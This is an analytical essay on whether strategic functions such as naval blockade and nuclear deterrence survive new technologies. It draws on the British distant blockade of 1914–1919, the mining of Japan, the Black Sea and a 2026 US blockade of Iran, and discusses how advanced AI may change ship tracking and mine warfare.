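# Which strategic functions survive a disruptive technology by changing method

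## What is a strategic function, and when has one survived a new technology?

A strategic function is an effect that a state seeks in its dealings with other states, such as preventing an attack or cutting off an enemy's trade. States have pursued some of these effects for centuries with very different tools. New technologies have repeatedly led to forecasts that states would no longer be able to perform a particular function, such as blockading a coast, checking compliance with a treaty or reading a rival's messages. Often the technology ended only the current method. Distinguishing these two outcomes requires a careful definition of the function, because any function can seem to survive if it is defined broadly enough, or to have ended if it is defined narrowly enough.

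The Royal Navy's plans before the First World War are a small example. Its admirals had traditionally expected to blockade an enemy from just outside its ports, a *close blockade*. By about 1912 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, had accepted that mines, torpedoes and submarines made this impractical off the German coast. In August 1913 Admiral Sir George Callaghan, who commanded the main fleet at home, argued for guarding the exits from the North Sea instead. This would keep the battleships away from surprise attack and place any battle near British bases and far from German ones. When war came, Britain imposed this *distant blockade*, and its cruisers stopped merchant ships on the northern route and searched them for cargo bound for Germany.

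Historians still argue about the details. Shawn Grimes traces the plan back to 1897–1907 and dates its adoption to late 1912, where earlier writers had put it in July 1914. *An 'Intermediate Blockade'?* argues that the Admiralty never planned a line of ships across the middle of the North Sea, as many historians had believed, and intended only patrols there. Neither correction changes the fact that Britain gave up the close blockade but continued to blockade Germany until 1919.

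Strategists have no settled vocabulary for this, so this section uses working definitions chosen to make cases comparable. A *function* is an effect, described without the weapon or technique that produces it. The strategic theorist Colin Gray's "strategic effect", which he defined as the "impact of strategic performance on the course of events" (the phrase appears in The Strategy Bridge's *Land Power*), is a similar idea. A *method* is the set of tools, places and organisation a state uses to perform a function at a given time. The definition includes organisation because equipment achieves nothing until people have worked out how to use it.

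A function has survived a new technology if the state can still produce the same effect, about as well as before, once the technology is in service and the other side is using it. A *relocated* function works by the same logic as before, but its decisive step now happens in another place, at another stage or in other hands. In the distant blockade, boarding parties still stopped ships and searched their holds, but much further from Germany. A *transformed* function continues, but something different now produces the effect. Close blockade had also let the British see German warships leaving harbour. Once British cruisers had left the German coast, the Admiralty instead got much of this warning from German naval radio messages, which codebreakers in London were reading from late 1914.

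A function is *lost* when a state can no longer perform it by any available method, or has stopped seeking the effect. The usual candidate is defending a homeland against a large nuclear missile attack. A method is not available if it costs more than any government would pay. A state may stop seeking an effect because a new weapon made it hopeless or because its politics changed, so giving up a function does not by itself show that technology ended it.

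The distinction between a relocated function and a transformed one is not sharp. One way to draw it is to explain why the effect occurs before and after the new technology. If only the place in the explanation has changed, the function has relocated. Disputes over which label applies rarely matter much, but it matters a great deal whether the function was lost.

The idea that a task can outlive the method used to perform it is old. Johnsen (1997), in *The Future Roles of U.S. Military Power and Their Implications*, expected the American armed forces to go on deterring enemies, compelling them, reassuring allies and supporting the nation at home, but with different methods. Johnsen based this forecast on the end of the Cold War rather than on a new weapon. In Johnsen's view, a threat of nuclear retaliation against a small state without nuclear weapons would seem disproportionate and therefore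 not be believable, so conventional forces would have to do more of the deterring. In the historical cases, too, a method that changed after a new technology arrived may have changed for some other reason.

### Existing lists of functions

The best-known academic list comes from the political scientist Robert Art, whose 1980 article *To What Ends Military Power?* sorted the uses of military force into four. *Defence* means warding off an attack or reducing the damage it does. *Deterrence* means preventing an adversary from acting by threatening punishment. *Compellence* means getting an adversary to stop or start doing something. *Swaggering* means displaying military power for prestige, usually by holding exercises or acquiring the most advanced weapons.

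Art asked what nuclear weapons had done to each function on the list, much as a study of new technology should. Defence had lost ground, since states with large nuclear arsenals could do little to protect themselves from one another, while deterrence and swaggering had gained. Physically using nuclear weapons to compel anyone had become almost unthinkable. Art added that nuclear weapons did not account for every change and that other military forces remained useful. The effects therefore differed by function, which a single statement about what the bomb did to "military power" would have hidden.

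Art also held that the four categories "analytically exhaust the functions that force can serve". This strong claim depends heavily on the fourth category, swaggering, which Art defined partly as whatever is left over after the other three. A blogger attacked the claim in *North Korean Swaggering and Robert J. Art's Four Purposes of Force* (2010), posted the day North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong. North Korea's state media called the shelling retaliation for military exercises near the border. But the South had often held such exercises, usually without any armed response, and a handover of power was under way in the North. The blogger concluded that the motive was prestige. If so, the shelling was a violent form of swaggering, and Art's table includes only peaceful forms.

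A single case, interpreted on the day it happened, is weak evidence about North Korean motives. The objection to the list is stronger, because a list with a category for leftovers can never be incomplete and so cannot show whether a function has vanished. Art conceded that outsiders can never be sure of a state's motives and cannot rely on its official statements. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a state has "stopped seeking" an effect.

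Governments keep lists too. Planners in Paris set out six strategic functions in France's *National strategic review* (2022):

- knowledge, appreciation and anticipation, which takes in intelligence, diplomacy, foresight and the management of information, and feeds all the others;
- deterrence, meaning the protection of France from any state's aggression against its vital interests;
- protection and resilience, at home and in the overseas territories, against threats that now include cuts in supplies of food and energy;
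- prevention, which includes work against arms trafficking and the spread of weapons of mass destruction;
- intervention abroad;
- influence, the one new entry in 2022.

In *National Strategic Review 2025*, a commentary for the think tank Institut Montaigne, Leblanc (2025) traces the first five functions to a French White Paper of 2008 and notes that the government kept all six when it revised its strategic review in 2025. Leblanc criticizes the 2022 text for treating influence as a function in one place, a field of competition in another and a policy in a third. Leblanc also objects that the objectives in the 2025 edition contribute to the functions, when one would expect functions to serve objectives.

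That criticism also bears on the definition used here, since "an effect that a state seeks" sounds like an end in itself. But a function lies between broad interests, such as survival or prosperity, and the tools used to pursue them, such as ships and satellites. A captain on patrol treats stopping an enemy's imports as an end, while a cabinet that wants to win the war treats it as a means.

By that standard, some French entries mix function and method. The deterrence entry deals entirely with nuclear weapons, including the airborne and seaborne forces that carry them. Under the working definition, the function is preventing aggression against France's vital interests, and the nuclear forces are the method. Intervention is an activity with three separate purposes, including rescuing French nationals and meeting international responsibilities. New air defences could make one of those purposes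 much harder to achieve without affecting another.

Official lists also grow more easily than they shrink. France added influence to its list and removed nothing. Johnsen added "preventive defense", which means shaping conditions so that threats never emerge, and kept all four traditional roles. So a function's continued presence on an official list is weak evidence that anyone can still perform it.

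### Deterrence, blockade, verification and intelligence collection

Deterrence is persuading an adversary not to act, either by threatening punishment or by making success look unlikely, which strategists call *denial*. (Art's definition covers only punishment.) Schelling explained in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that punishment works differently from ordinary fighting. Force that seizes or destroys works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but inflicting pain gains nothing directly. It matters only through what the victim does to avoid it, so there has to be a victim with something to lose. A threat of nuclear punishment depends heavily on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence is hard to study because it succeeds when no attack happens, and there may be many other reasons for that.

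A blockade physically stops ships, and the goods in them, from reaching or leaving an enemy's coast, whereas embargoes and sanctions are legal barriers to trade. Much of the work therefore involves neutral merchants, who have to submit to searches for contraband, meaning goods the blockading power has forbidden. A blockade can aim to wear down an enemy's war industry or to push its government into a settlement. Some historians consider the word "blockade" inaccurate for what Britain did to German trade from 1914, although nearly everyone uses it.

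Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Typically the parties declare what they hold, or agree on what they may not hold. Each side then collects evidence through on-site inspectors or through its own satellites and other remote sensors (*national technical means* in treaty language). Officials compare the evidence with the declarations and decide whether a discrepancy is cheating, an error or a misreading. No system catches everything, but the usual standard is that it should catch a violation big enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond.

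Intelligence collection is learning what others hide. Its sources include agents, photographs and *signals intelligence*, which comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals. It shares many sensors with verification, but it needs no agreement, and the target usually tries to defeat it. French planners worry about saturation by irrelevant or manipulated information, and emphasize filtering, ranking and passing on what is collected. A service could intercept more than ever and learn less, so the volume of intercepted traffic is a poor measure of how well the function is working.

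### How to describe a function without deciding the answer

The claim that functions usually survive new technologies could easily be empty, because almost any new weapon will end a function described in enough detail, and none will end one described vaguely. In the British case, whether the function survived has a different answer at each level of description.

| What Britain was trying to do | What failure would look like | Verdict after mines, torpedoes and submarines |
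| --- | --- | --- |
| Station warships off German ports | No ships on station | Lost |
| Stop enough seaborne cargo to leave German industry short of materials | Merchant ships keep getting through and industry stays supplied | Relocated |
| Hurt the German economy | Hard to say | Survives whatever happens |

All three rows describe the same navy in the same years. The top row defines the function as a method, so a change of method counts as the end of the function. The bottom row defines it so broadly that bombing, sanctions or forging a banknote would count as continuing it. Only under the middle row's definition could the function have either survived or ended, so it is the only one worth testing.

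People end up in the top row without noticing, because they think first of what they know how to do. *Antecedents to Strategy* (Rubel, 2019) describes an exercise aboard an American aircraft carrier in which staff officers had to plan a bombing campaign to make a dictator stop sponsoring terrorism. A dozen senior officers argued for hours about which targets their aircraft could hit, but hardly anyone asked how destroying those targets would change the dictator's mind.

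The rule for choosing a level is to specify the effect, its target and the standard of success before looking at the outcome.

Whether a threat deters depends on its target. Johnsen doubted that nuclear threats would deter terrorist or criminal groups, which might not expect retaliation or might not mind it. The claim that deterrence still works is therefore neither true nor false unless it specifies who is deterring whom, and from what.

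Most of the difficulty in judging whether a function has survived lies in choosing the standard of success. Rubel discusses Admiral Dönitz's claim that the German submarines he commanded in the Second World War would "bring England to its knees". That could mean removing Britain's ability to go on fighting. Rubel doubts that the submarines could have done this without an invasion, since Britain could continue as long as it had its fleet. It could also mean hurting Britain until its government agreed to negotiate. Success would then have depended on how easily Churchill would give way, which could not be judged from sinking figures alone. An analyst who chooses a standard after seeing the result can describe the same campaign as a near success or a misconceived failure.

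Rubel sorts the uses of force by how they bring about a result. *Definitive* force settles the matter without the enemy's cooperation, as when troops take a hill. *Coercive* force needs the enemy to decide to give in. *Catalytic* force tries to set off some further event, such as a coup, and *expressive* force vents anger or sends a message without a clear objective. If a state used to get an effect definitively and now gets it by coercion, the function has been transformed, even if its name and budget are the same. It can also now fail because the enemy refuses to give in.

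A forecaster can easily fix the terms in advance, but a historian cannot fully do so, because everybody knows how 1914 turned out. The best substitute is to take the effect and the standard from what officials wrote in war plans, treaty negotiations or budget requests before the technology was tested. However, officials may conceal what they want, and a single method often serves several functions. The close blockade stopped trade and watched the enemy fleet, and these functions had different fates after the cruisers withdrew, so they need separate verdicts.

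The rule also does not identify a single correct level of description, so two careful analysts could each fix their terms in advance, choose different levels and reach opposite verdicts. No definition will remove this problem entirely, but two checks reduce it. The first is to reject any description, such as "hurting the economy", for which nobody can say beforehand what failure would look like. The second is to ask whether the person who wanted the effect would have minded the change. A minister who wanted German imports stopped had little reason to care whether the cruisers were off Heligoland or off Shetland, so a description that depends on the cruisers' position is too narrow. Where two reasonable levels still give different verdicts, as they do when homeland defence fails but the threat of retaliation keeps attackers away, the analyst should report both.

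### What counts as advanced AI

Advanced AI here means general systems that can do long stretches of skilled cognitive work, such as carrying out research, writing software or planning an operation. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *AI and International Security*, written at OpenAI, one of the companies that build such systems. They exclude narrow uses such as image recognition and the last stage of targeting, but note that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised jobs.

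This makes AI an odd fit with the earlier cases. A torpedo threatens ships within its range, whereas a general AI system can help whichever side runs it to design better sensors, sift intercepted messages, plan a deception and work on countermeasures to all of these. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to act through what they call functions of statecraft, including faster science, situational awareness, planning and forecasting. Here these count as ingredients of methods, and nearly every strategic function draws on them. The extent of the change will also depend on the organisational half of method. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it.

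Pruet and colleagues' main example concerns submarines. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. Ten years at that speed equals a century of ordinary progress, so the sensors of 2040 would be about as good as those otherwise due in 2130. That is some fifty years after the planned retirement of the last of the new American Columbia-class missile submarines, which would not yet have made its first deployment by 2040. The tenfold figure is an assumption for the example, not a forecast. As in 1914, the level of description matters. Sensors that good might end the method of hiding missiles under the sea. Whether they would also end the second strike depends on what else a state could do to keep some of its weapons safe, and on what its adversary would have to believe before risking an attack.

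## Did torpedoes, mines and drones end the naval blockade?

In 1895 the Royal United Service Institution, a British military institute, commissioned a paper from the American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan. It asked whether a navy could still maintain a close blockade "under present conditions of steam, steel and torpedo-boats", and what would have to change if it could not. Britain had fought Napoleon with squadrons that waited for months outside French harbours, so its whole naval strategy depended on the answer. According to a historian on the blog Defence in Depth (2015), steam had raised doubts about close blockade early in the nineteenth century, and new underwater weapons set off a wider debate in the 1880s and 1890s.

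The doubters were right that navies could no longer station warships off a well-defended port, but countries still use blockades. In early December 2026, the United States is blockading Iran.

### Why ships off a port became vulnerable

A sailing squadron blockading a harbour had to worry about weather, rocks and the guns of the forts, but it burned no fuel, and supply ships could keep it there for months. A steamship has to keep its boilers lit to be ready to move, so some of a steam squadron was always away coaling, while the blockaded ships could come out in any wind with full bunkers.

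The torpedo gave the defender a cheap way to sink a battleship. Early torpedo boats had a short range and handled badly in rough water, but a close blockade brought their targets within a few hours' steaming, so they could leave after dark, attack and be home by morning. A blockader therefore needed a screen of destroyers, which had to go home for coal even more often than the battleships. Mines added to the danger because a blockading squadron patrols the same water day after day, so the defender knows where to lay them. Submarines could also attack in daylight. On 22 September 1914 a single German submarine, U-9, sank three old British cruisers on patrol off the Dutch coast in about an hour and a half, killing more than 1,400 men.

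Most of these dangers fell off steeply with distance from the enemy's harbours, so the simplest countermeasure was to move away. Doing so also spoiled the German war plan. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, Britain's plan of 1908 called for a close blockade, partly in the hope of provoking the German fleet into a battle it would lose. The Germans planned to wear the British down with torpedo boats and submarines near the island of Heligoland, then fight once the odds were even. Some German officers suspected that the British would stay away, but they never found a satisfactory response to that possibility. The German battle fleet spent the opening months of the war waiting for an attack that did not come.

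### The hope that submarines would bring close blockade back

In July 1913 the Admiralty's War Staff suggested that better submarines might "enable us to revive the strategy of close blockade", and building enough of them soon became official policy. Until they arrived, cruisers would have to watch a very large area of the North Sea, an arrangement the planners called "probably temporary".

A historian writing on Defence in Depth argues that the Admiralty's plans of 1913 undermine the usual account that new weapons had ended close blockade. On this view, the means changed but the strategy stayed much the same. The weapons that had driven the cruisers away seemed, a few years later, to offer a way to resume close blockade. But the plans are evidence of what the Admiralty hoped for, and only weak evidence of what submarines could actually do.

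The planners also wrote of "close observation of the enemy's ports", but a close blockade had to stop merchant ships as well as watch for them. A submarine can watch a harbour mouth well enough, but its crew is too small to search merchant ships and sail them into port, and it is very vulnerable on the surface while it tries. In practice it can stop trade only by sinking ships, which is how Germany, not Britain, tried to run a blockade.

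### Closing the North Sea, 1914–1919

The British retreat was workable because Britain lies across both exits from the North Sea. A ship bound for Hamburg had to pass either through the English Channel or around the north of Scotland. According to *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer 2020), a patrol at Dover controlled the Channel easily, while the Tenth Cruiser Squadron, which grew from eight ships to about forty, covered the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland for three and a half years. Winter storms and submarine raids soon battered the squadron's old cruisers, and the navy replaced them with lightly armed merchant ships, which stood up better to the weather.

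Boarding parties settled little on the spot. The squadron sent suspicious ships to Kirkwall in the Orkneys, or later to Lerwick or Stornoway, where customs officers checked the cargo, owners and consignees. They telegraphed the details to London, where a committee from several departments decided whether to release the ship, unload part of its cargo or send everything to a prize court, which ruled on captured property. The navy knew which ships to stop because consuls, clerks and informants in New York and other neutral ports were copying ships' manifests and tracking cargoes. The decisive step in the blockade now took place in London instead of outside German harbours, and civilians had taken over much of the sailors' work.

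Germany's merchant fleet was out of action within a week. Of roughly 1,500 ships, the Allies captured 245, 1,059 took refuge in neutral ports and 221 could sail only in the Baltic. Neutral trade was much harder to stop. In a year, American exports from New York to Germany fell from 90.7 million dollars to 5.8 million, while exports from New York to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose by almost the same amount, from 20 million to 104 million. From 1915 the Allies pressed the neutrals to limit their imports to pre-war levels, so that they would have nothing left over to pass on to Germany. The Dutch and others then sold Germany their own food and imported more for themselves. Germany's chancellor told a closed meeting of politicians that without such supplies the country would have lost the war in early 1916.

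Germany could get around the blockade through the Netherlands until the United States entered the First World War in 1917 and put an embargo on the Netherlands. By 1918 German imports had fallen to about a fifth of their pre-war volume.

The blockade may not explain all of that fall, or all of the hunger in Germany. Between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died of diseases related to hunger, and Germans blamed the "hunger blockade". Kramer disagrees. Germany was at war with many of its best suppliers, who would not have sold to it even without a blockade. Two-thirds of the men working on German farms had joined the army, and the state set maximum food prices so clumsily that farmers hid their crops. Chemists replaced Chilean nitrate with nitrogen taken from the air, and by the end of 1915 this and a related process supplied 90 per cent of what the explosives industry needed. Steel output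 fell mainly for want of workers. The evidence that the blockade caused shortages is stronger for oil, lubricants and rubber, which the army was running short of by October 1918.

The distant blockade therefore did stop seaborne cargo, but only slowly, and a lot still got through for more than two years. It did less to cripple German industry than either side believed at the time. Kramer rejects Nicholas Lambert's 2012 argument that Britain had planned a quick economic knockout, because nearly all the pre-war documents describe a slow weapon. The planners expected the blockade to work slowly, so its slowness was not a failure by their own standard.

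### The rule that a blockade must be effective

During the Napoleonic Wars, governments declared whole coasts closed without having the ships to close them, then seized neutral vessels for ignoring the declaration. In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, the European powers agreed that a blockade binds neutrals only if it is effective, meaning that it is maintained by "a force sufficient really to prevent access to the coast of the enemy".

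Those words describe an effect and do not mention where the ships must be. Lawyers nevertheless came to read the rule as requiring a patrol outside the enemy's ports, since in 1856 nobody could prevent access from anywhere else. Under that reading, the British had no lawful blockade in 1915, because their patrols were hundreds of miles from Germany. The patrols also obstructed trade with neutral ports such as Copenhagen and Rotterdam, which a blockade was not supposed to do, and they could not stop Swedish ships from crossing the Baltic to Germany. In October 1915 the American government called the system "ineffective, illegal, and indefensible". A memorandum to Britain's Imperial War Conference argued that a patrol off the German ports would be useless because German trade would flow through neutral ones.

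Britain justified its order of March 1915 as a reprisal for the German submarine campaign and avoided the word "blockade" in public, but it set up a Ministry of Blockade eleven months later.

The law has since changed to match the practice. The San Remo Manual of 1994, in which a group of legal experts set out the law of naval warfare, still requires a blockade to be effective, but it allows the blockading force to stay at whatever distance it needs for military reasons. It still forbids closing neutral ports.

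### Mines and submarines as the blockaders

Germany's submarine campaign against Britain did away with stopping and searching ships. In 1916 the navy's chief of staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, proposed that submarines sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month. He expected fear to keep away at least two-fifths of neutral shipping as well. Traffic to Britain would then fall by 39 per cent in five months, and hunger would force the government to sue for peace. In the first four months of the 1917 campaign the submarines beat the target, averaging nearly 630,000 tons a month. Then Britain organised merchant ships into escorted convoys. Kramer counts 16,693 ships in convoys to or from the United Kingdom, of which 99.1 per cent arrived.

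American forces did to Japan what Holtzendorff had hoped to do to Britain. Japan began the Pacific war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and added about 4 million by building, capture and requisition. By August 1945 it had lost 8.9 million tons, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), and submarines accounted for 55 per cent of the loss. Mines accounted for 9 per cent, most of it in the last months. From late March 1945 B-29 bombers dropped about 12,000 mines into Japanese harbours and straits in roughly 1,500 flights. The mines sank or damaged about 670 ships, and the Americans lost 15 aircraft.

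The mining of Japan's harbours was a return to close blockade, but without blockading ships. Mines, which had helped drive cruisers away from enemy harbours, now did the cruisers' job. The blockade's effect no longer depended on deciding which cargoes to let through, so in the terms used here the function had been transformed. A minefield cannot let through a neutral ship with an innocent cargo, which would have been a serious diplomatic problem in 1915, but hardly any neutral trade with Japan remained when its harbours were mined.

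The Black Sea is the best recent evidence that cheap weapons can end a blockade. Russia's navy closed Ukraine's ports in February 2022, and a deal brokered by the United Nations and Turkey let grain out from that summer until Russia withdrew in July 2023. By then Ukraine, which had almost no warships, had used missiles and explosive uncrewed boats to sink or drive off Russian ships in the western part of the sea. In August it opened its own shipping corridor, and exports recovered. Russia had no good position farther away from which to continue the blockade, because Turkey controls the exits from the sea and ships leaving Ukraine stayed close to the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria, both members of NATO. Russia could still bomb the ports, and did, but its attempt to stop ships at sea had failed, as much because of geography as because of drones.

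### The American blockade of Iran in 2026

Geography favours the United States in the Persian Gulf. Most of Iran's oil leaves from Kharg Island, deep inside the Gulf, and the only way out by sea is the Strait of Hormuz, about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest. American warships can therefore wait outside the strait, much as the British did at the exits of the North Sea.

The war began on 28 February 2026 and the first blockade began in April. On the day the blockade started, ABC News' *How the US Navy could enforce a blockade of Iran's ports* (2026) reported 16 American warships in the region, including 11 destroyers, most of them in the Arabian Sea and none inside the Gulf. Hilotin's *Iran oil exports collapse* (2026) reported that Iranian oil exports were down 89 per cent by June. Washington lifted the blockade that month under a short-lived agreement and reimposed it on 14 July.

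The terms of the US blockade of Iran are close to those of a textbook blockade. It covers every Iranian port, oil terminal and coastal area and applies to ships of all flags, according to Defense News' *US to begin enforcing maritime blockade on Iran on Tuesday* (2026). Neutral ships bound for other countries may pass. The forces include two aircraft carriers, destroyers, surveillance drones, F-35 and F-15 jets, helicopters and Marines trained to board ships, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Central Command highlights military assets used in Iran blockade*.

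Most ships turn back without any use of force. By 11 November Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had turned back nearly 150 ships since July and disabled five, according to Israel National News' *US CENTCOM* (2026). It usually disables a ship by aiming a precision munition at the stern, which wrecks the propulsion and leaves the crew unhurt. Al-Monitor's *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026) reports that aircraft did this on 26 November to the *Pacific Archer*, a Palau-flagged ship leaving the port of Bandar Abbas. Central Command had also destroyed 13 commercial vessels by early October, including ships it linked to the smuggling network of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to a statement carried by Seapower's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026).

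The blockade has cut exports more than Britain managed to before 1918. Iran loaded no crude oil onto tankers in September or October, according to Bloomberg ship-tracking estimates cited in gCaptain's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026). At least 54 tankers were idling off the coast. Some exports still got through, as in 1915. Between 200,000 and 300,000 barrels a day reached the market through Iraq, and about 11 small carriers of liquefied petroleum gas slipped past the patrols. In November Central Command set up a 20-person task force in Florida to target traffic across Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea, where destroyers are no use.

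Central Command, which is enforcing the blockade, estimates the lost oil sales at $30 billion or more, a figure that has had little independent checking. The tracking data are stronger evidence that the oil stopped, but they cannot show that stopping it worked as coercion. The oil analyst Fereidun Fesharaki judged in early November that the two sides were further from a settlement than before the June agreement, and Iran had made no major concession. On 4 December *Iran Shipping Update* (2026), published by UANI, an American group that campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme, described the blockade as still in force and still holding down oil exports.

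### How Iran thins the traffic through Hormuz

Iran has been attacking other countries' shipping in the same strait with drones and missiles. The strait is still open, although an adviser to Iran's supreme leader said in late November that it would stay shut. Central Command counted nearly 4,000 ships through with American support by 11 November and said that the main lanes were clear of mines. But traffic is far below normal. In the week to 14 October, 254 ships passed through, about 70 per cent fewer than before the war, according to EconoTimes' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Recovers as Attacks Keep Insurance Premiums High* (2026). In the same article, the security consultant Hal Kempfer estimated that Iran targeted about 3 per cent of ships. That would be roughly eight a week, close to the nine attacks that British naval monitors logged in the first week of that month.

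A worked example helps explain how a 3 per cent chance of attack can keep most ships away. Its traffic and number of attacks are close to those in the October reports, and all the other figures are invented.

A tanker worth $100 million normally earns its owner $2 million for a round trip, which takes it through the strait twice. There are 250 passages and eight attacks a week, so the chance of attack is 3.2 per cent per passage. One attack in ten destroys the ship and the others do $10 million of damage, so the average loss per attack is $19 million. The expected loss is about $0.6 million per passage, or $1.2 million per round trip. Insurers charge twice the expected loss because one bad week could bring many claims at once. The premium of $2.4 million is more than the voyage earns, so the owner stays away, even though almost 97 per cent of passages are completed without an attack.

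| Passages a week | Attacks a week | Chance of attack per passage | Premium for a round trip | Owner's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 8 | 1% | $0.8 million | $1.2 million profit |
| 250 | 8 | 3.2% | $2.4 million | $0.4 million loss |

The number of attacks is the same in both rows. If Iran can manage only about eight a week, the risk to each ship is low enough at normal traffic for everybody to sail, and high enough at reduced traffic for most owners to stay away. Either level of traffic can sustain itself. An attacker who frightens off enough ships at the start needs fewer weapons to keep them away, and an escort that brings ships back in large numbers makes each of them safer. Convoys also relied on this in 1917, since a submarine that found forty ships together could still attack only a few.

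Owners can also pass the premium on to the customer. On a cargo of 2 million barrels, $2.4 million is $1.20 a barrel, which a refinery short of crude will pay. At the same rate, the premium on a smaller ship worth $25 million carrying 30,000 tons of grain would be about $0.6 million, or $20 a ton. That is 8 per cent of the price of grain at $250 a ton, and the buyer will probably look elsewhere.

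This may explain a mismatch in the October reports. Oil shipments were approaching pre-war levels, according to *Iran Ramps Up Ship Attacks in Hormuz as Oil, Gas Flows Rise* (Longley, Liao and Smith, 2026), but the number of ships was still down by more than two-thirds. Some of the gap may also be a counting error. *No Lights, No Radio* (Longley, 2026) describes tankers that cross without lights or radio, which monitors could easily miss.

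The insurance market reacted roughly as the example implies. In July London insurers were getting fewer inquiries for the strait and some were charging more, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026). *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026) reported that by late September the cost of covering a tanker from Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port, which bypasses Hormuz, had tripled in a few weeks. But real owners' decisions depend on more than premiums and freight, since crews can refuse to go and governments can insure ships themselves when private cover becomes too expensive.

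Iran has achieved something weaker than a blockade. It cannot let through the ships it chooses and turn away the rest, as the Americans can, and earlier waves of attacks cut oil shipments only briefly. Its method follows Holtzendorff's logic and works mostly by deterring ships from setting out.

### What AI changes

A navy that lets some ships through its blockade has to identify each one, and AI helps most with this task. In 1915 it took informants, clerks and copied manifests. Today most large merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and satellites photograph the ones that do not. Software can continuously match the broadcasts with the photographs over a whole sea. General AI systems could also do much of the clerks' work, such as tracing a ship's owners through shell companies or comparing its papers with its past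 voyages.

Ship trackers can already search for tankers that have stopped broadcasting. MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) reports data from Windward, a company that sells AI-based ship tracking. Of 47 tankers in the Gulf with links to Iran, 22 had stopped broadcasting, 14 of them since the blockade began. Automated detection in satellite images of Kharg Island found no silent tanker at either loading terminal between 18 September and 1 November. But Windward could not tell whether Iran was filling tanks on shore, shutting down wells, or loading tankers between satellite passes.

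Evasion has kept pace so far. A ship can broadcast a false position, appearing to load in Saudi Arabia while it is in Iran. It can also transfer its cargo to another vessel at sea or sail under a second name. AI should make this easier, because it can produce forged papers, invented companies and a plausible false track that are consistent with one another. But it cannot hide a 300-metre steel hull from satellites for long, and a tanker has to load at one of a few known terminals. I therefore expect AI to give blockaders the advantage in locating ships and smugglers the advantage in concealing who owns them and what they carry.

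Blockaders can again watch ports closely, as they did in the old close blockade. Satellites now monitor Kharg more steadily than any cruiser could monitor a German port, while the ships that use this information wait in the Gulf of Oman.

Uncrewed aircraft and boats can take over some of a blockade's patrol work. Large American drones already track ships around Iran, and some are armed. Uncrewed boats could patrol close to a hostile coast, where the navy would risk equipment but no crew. That weakens the reason for withdrawing the cruisers from Heligoland. A blockader can turn a ship back by radio or fire at its stern without a crew on the spot, but searching a hold still takes people. A blockader that relies on machines will probably search fewer ships and guess more often what they carry, and its mistakes will harm neutral ships.

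Today's mines react to a ship's noise, magnetism or pressure by fixed rules, but future mines could choose their targets. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Intelligentized Naval Mines and U.S. Subsea Access in the Paracel Islands* (2026) describes Chinese research on seabed mines that would combine several sensors, learn from passing ships and select which to attack. These mines are still a concept, and the article discusses using them to keep out American submarines. It puts China's existing stock of mines at between 50,000 and 100,000. If the new mines were used against merchant shipping and could reliably spare some vessels, they could close a strait to one country's trade and leave it open to another's, which neither the minefields of 1945 nor Iran's drones could do. The proposed countermeasures are jamming and deception, and any merchant ship could try deception cheaply by imitating the sound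 of an exempt ship.

For a strong navy, AI mostly moves more of the work of a blockade ashore. Software and analysts there take over identification from boarding parties, but stopping ships still depends on the threat of force at sea. For a weaker state on a narrow strait, cheap drones and mines have already turned blockade into a way of deterring ships through fear and insurance premiums, and AI would make the attacks more accurate. These states gain the most new capability, because they could never have kept a line of cruisers at sea. But they can threaten ships only within range of their weapons, and they can do little against a country with pipelines, land borders or a friendly coast its ships can follow. The states with most to lose depend on sea trade through another state's strait, and their useful countermeasures are mostly old ones: escorts, state insurance, stockpiles and a second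 route.

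## Has any technology so far ended deterrence?

No technology has yet ended nuclear deterrence between the major powers, although several have each made one method of maintaining it unsafe. The evidence is weaker than it is for blockade, because nobody can count the attacks that a threat prevented. But historians can check whether each side kept weapons that would survive an attack, and whether the other side had reason to believe they would survive.

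Deterring an enemy by threatening punishment has four requirements. The state needs a second-strike force, and it must make clear which actions would bring retaliation. The enemy must believe that the state's leaders would give the order, and the enemy's own leaders must weigh what they would lose against what they hope to gain. *Sea changes* (2016), an article on missile submarines, treats showing resolve and convincing the enemy of it as separate tasks, since a government can be sincere about a threat that nobody abroad takes seriously.

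New weapons mostly endanger one part of deterrence, the second-strike force. The other parts depend more on politics, but they also depend on that force, as Press (2023) points out in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. If a government can no longer retaliate, its enemy has little reason to wonder whether it would.

### Punishment without victory

Before 1945 a state usually had to win a good part of a war before it could devastate the enemy's cities. Bombing took years to have a decisive effect and depended on campaigns for control of the air. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, saw that the atomic bomb had removed this requirement. A few aircraft could now destroy a city, and wartime experience suggested that even an inferior air force could get some bombers through if it accepted heavy losses. A country that was losing, or had already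 lost its own cities, could still destroy the enemy's.

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. If it did, even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the losses. Retaliation did not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or even the belief that there was a good chance, would be enough. Brodie wrote that the American military had existed chiefly to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

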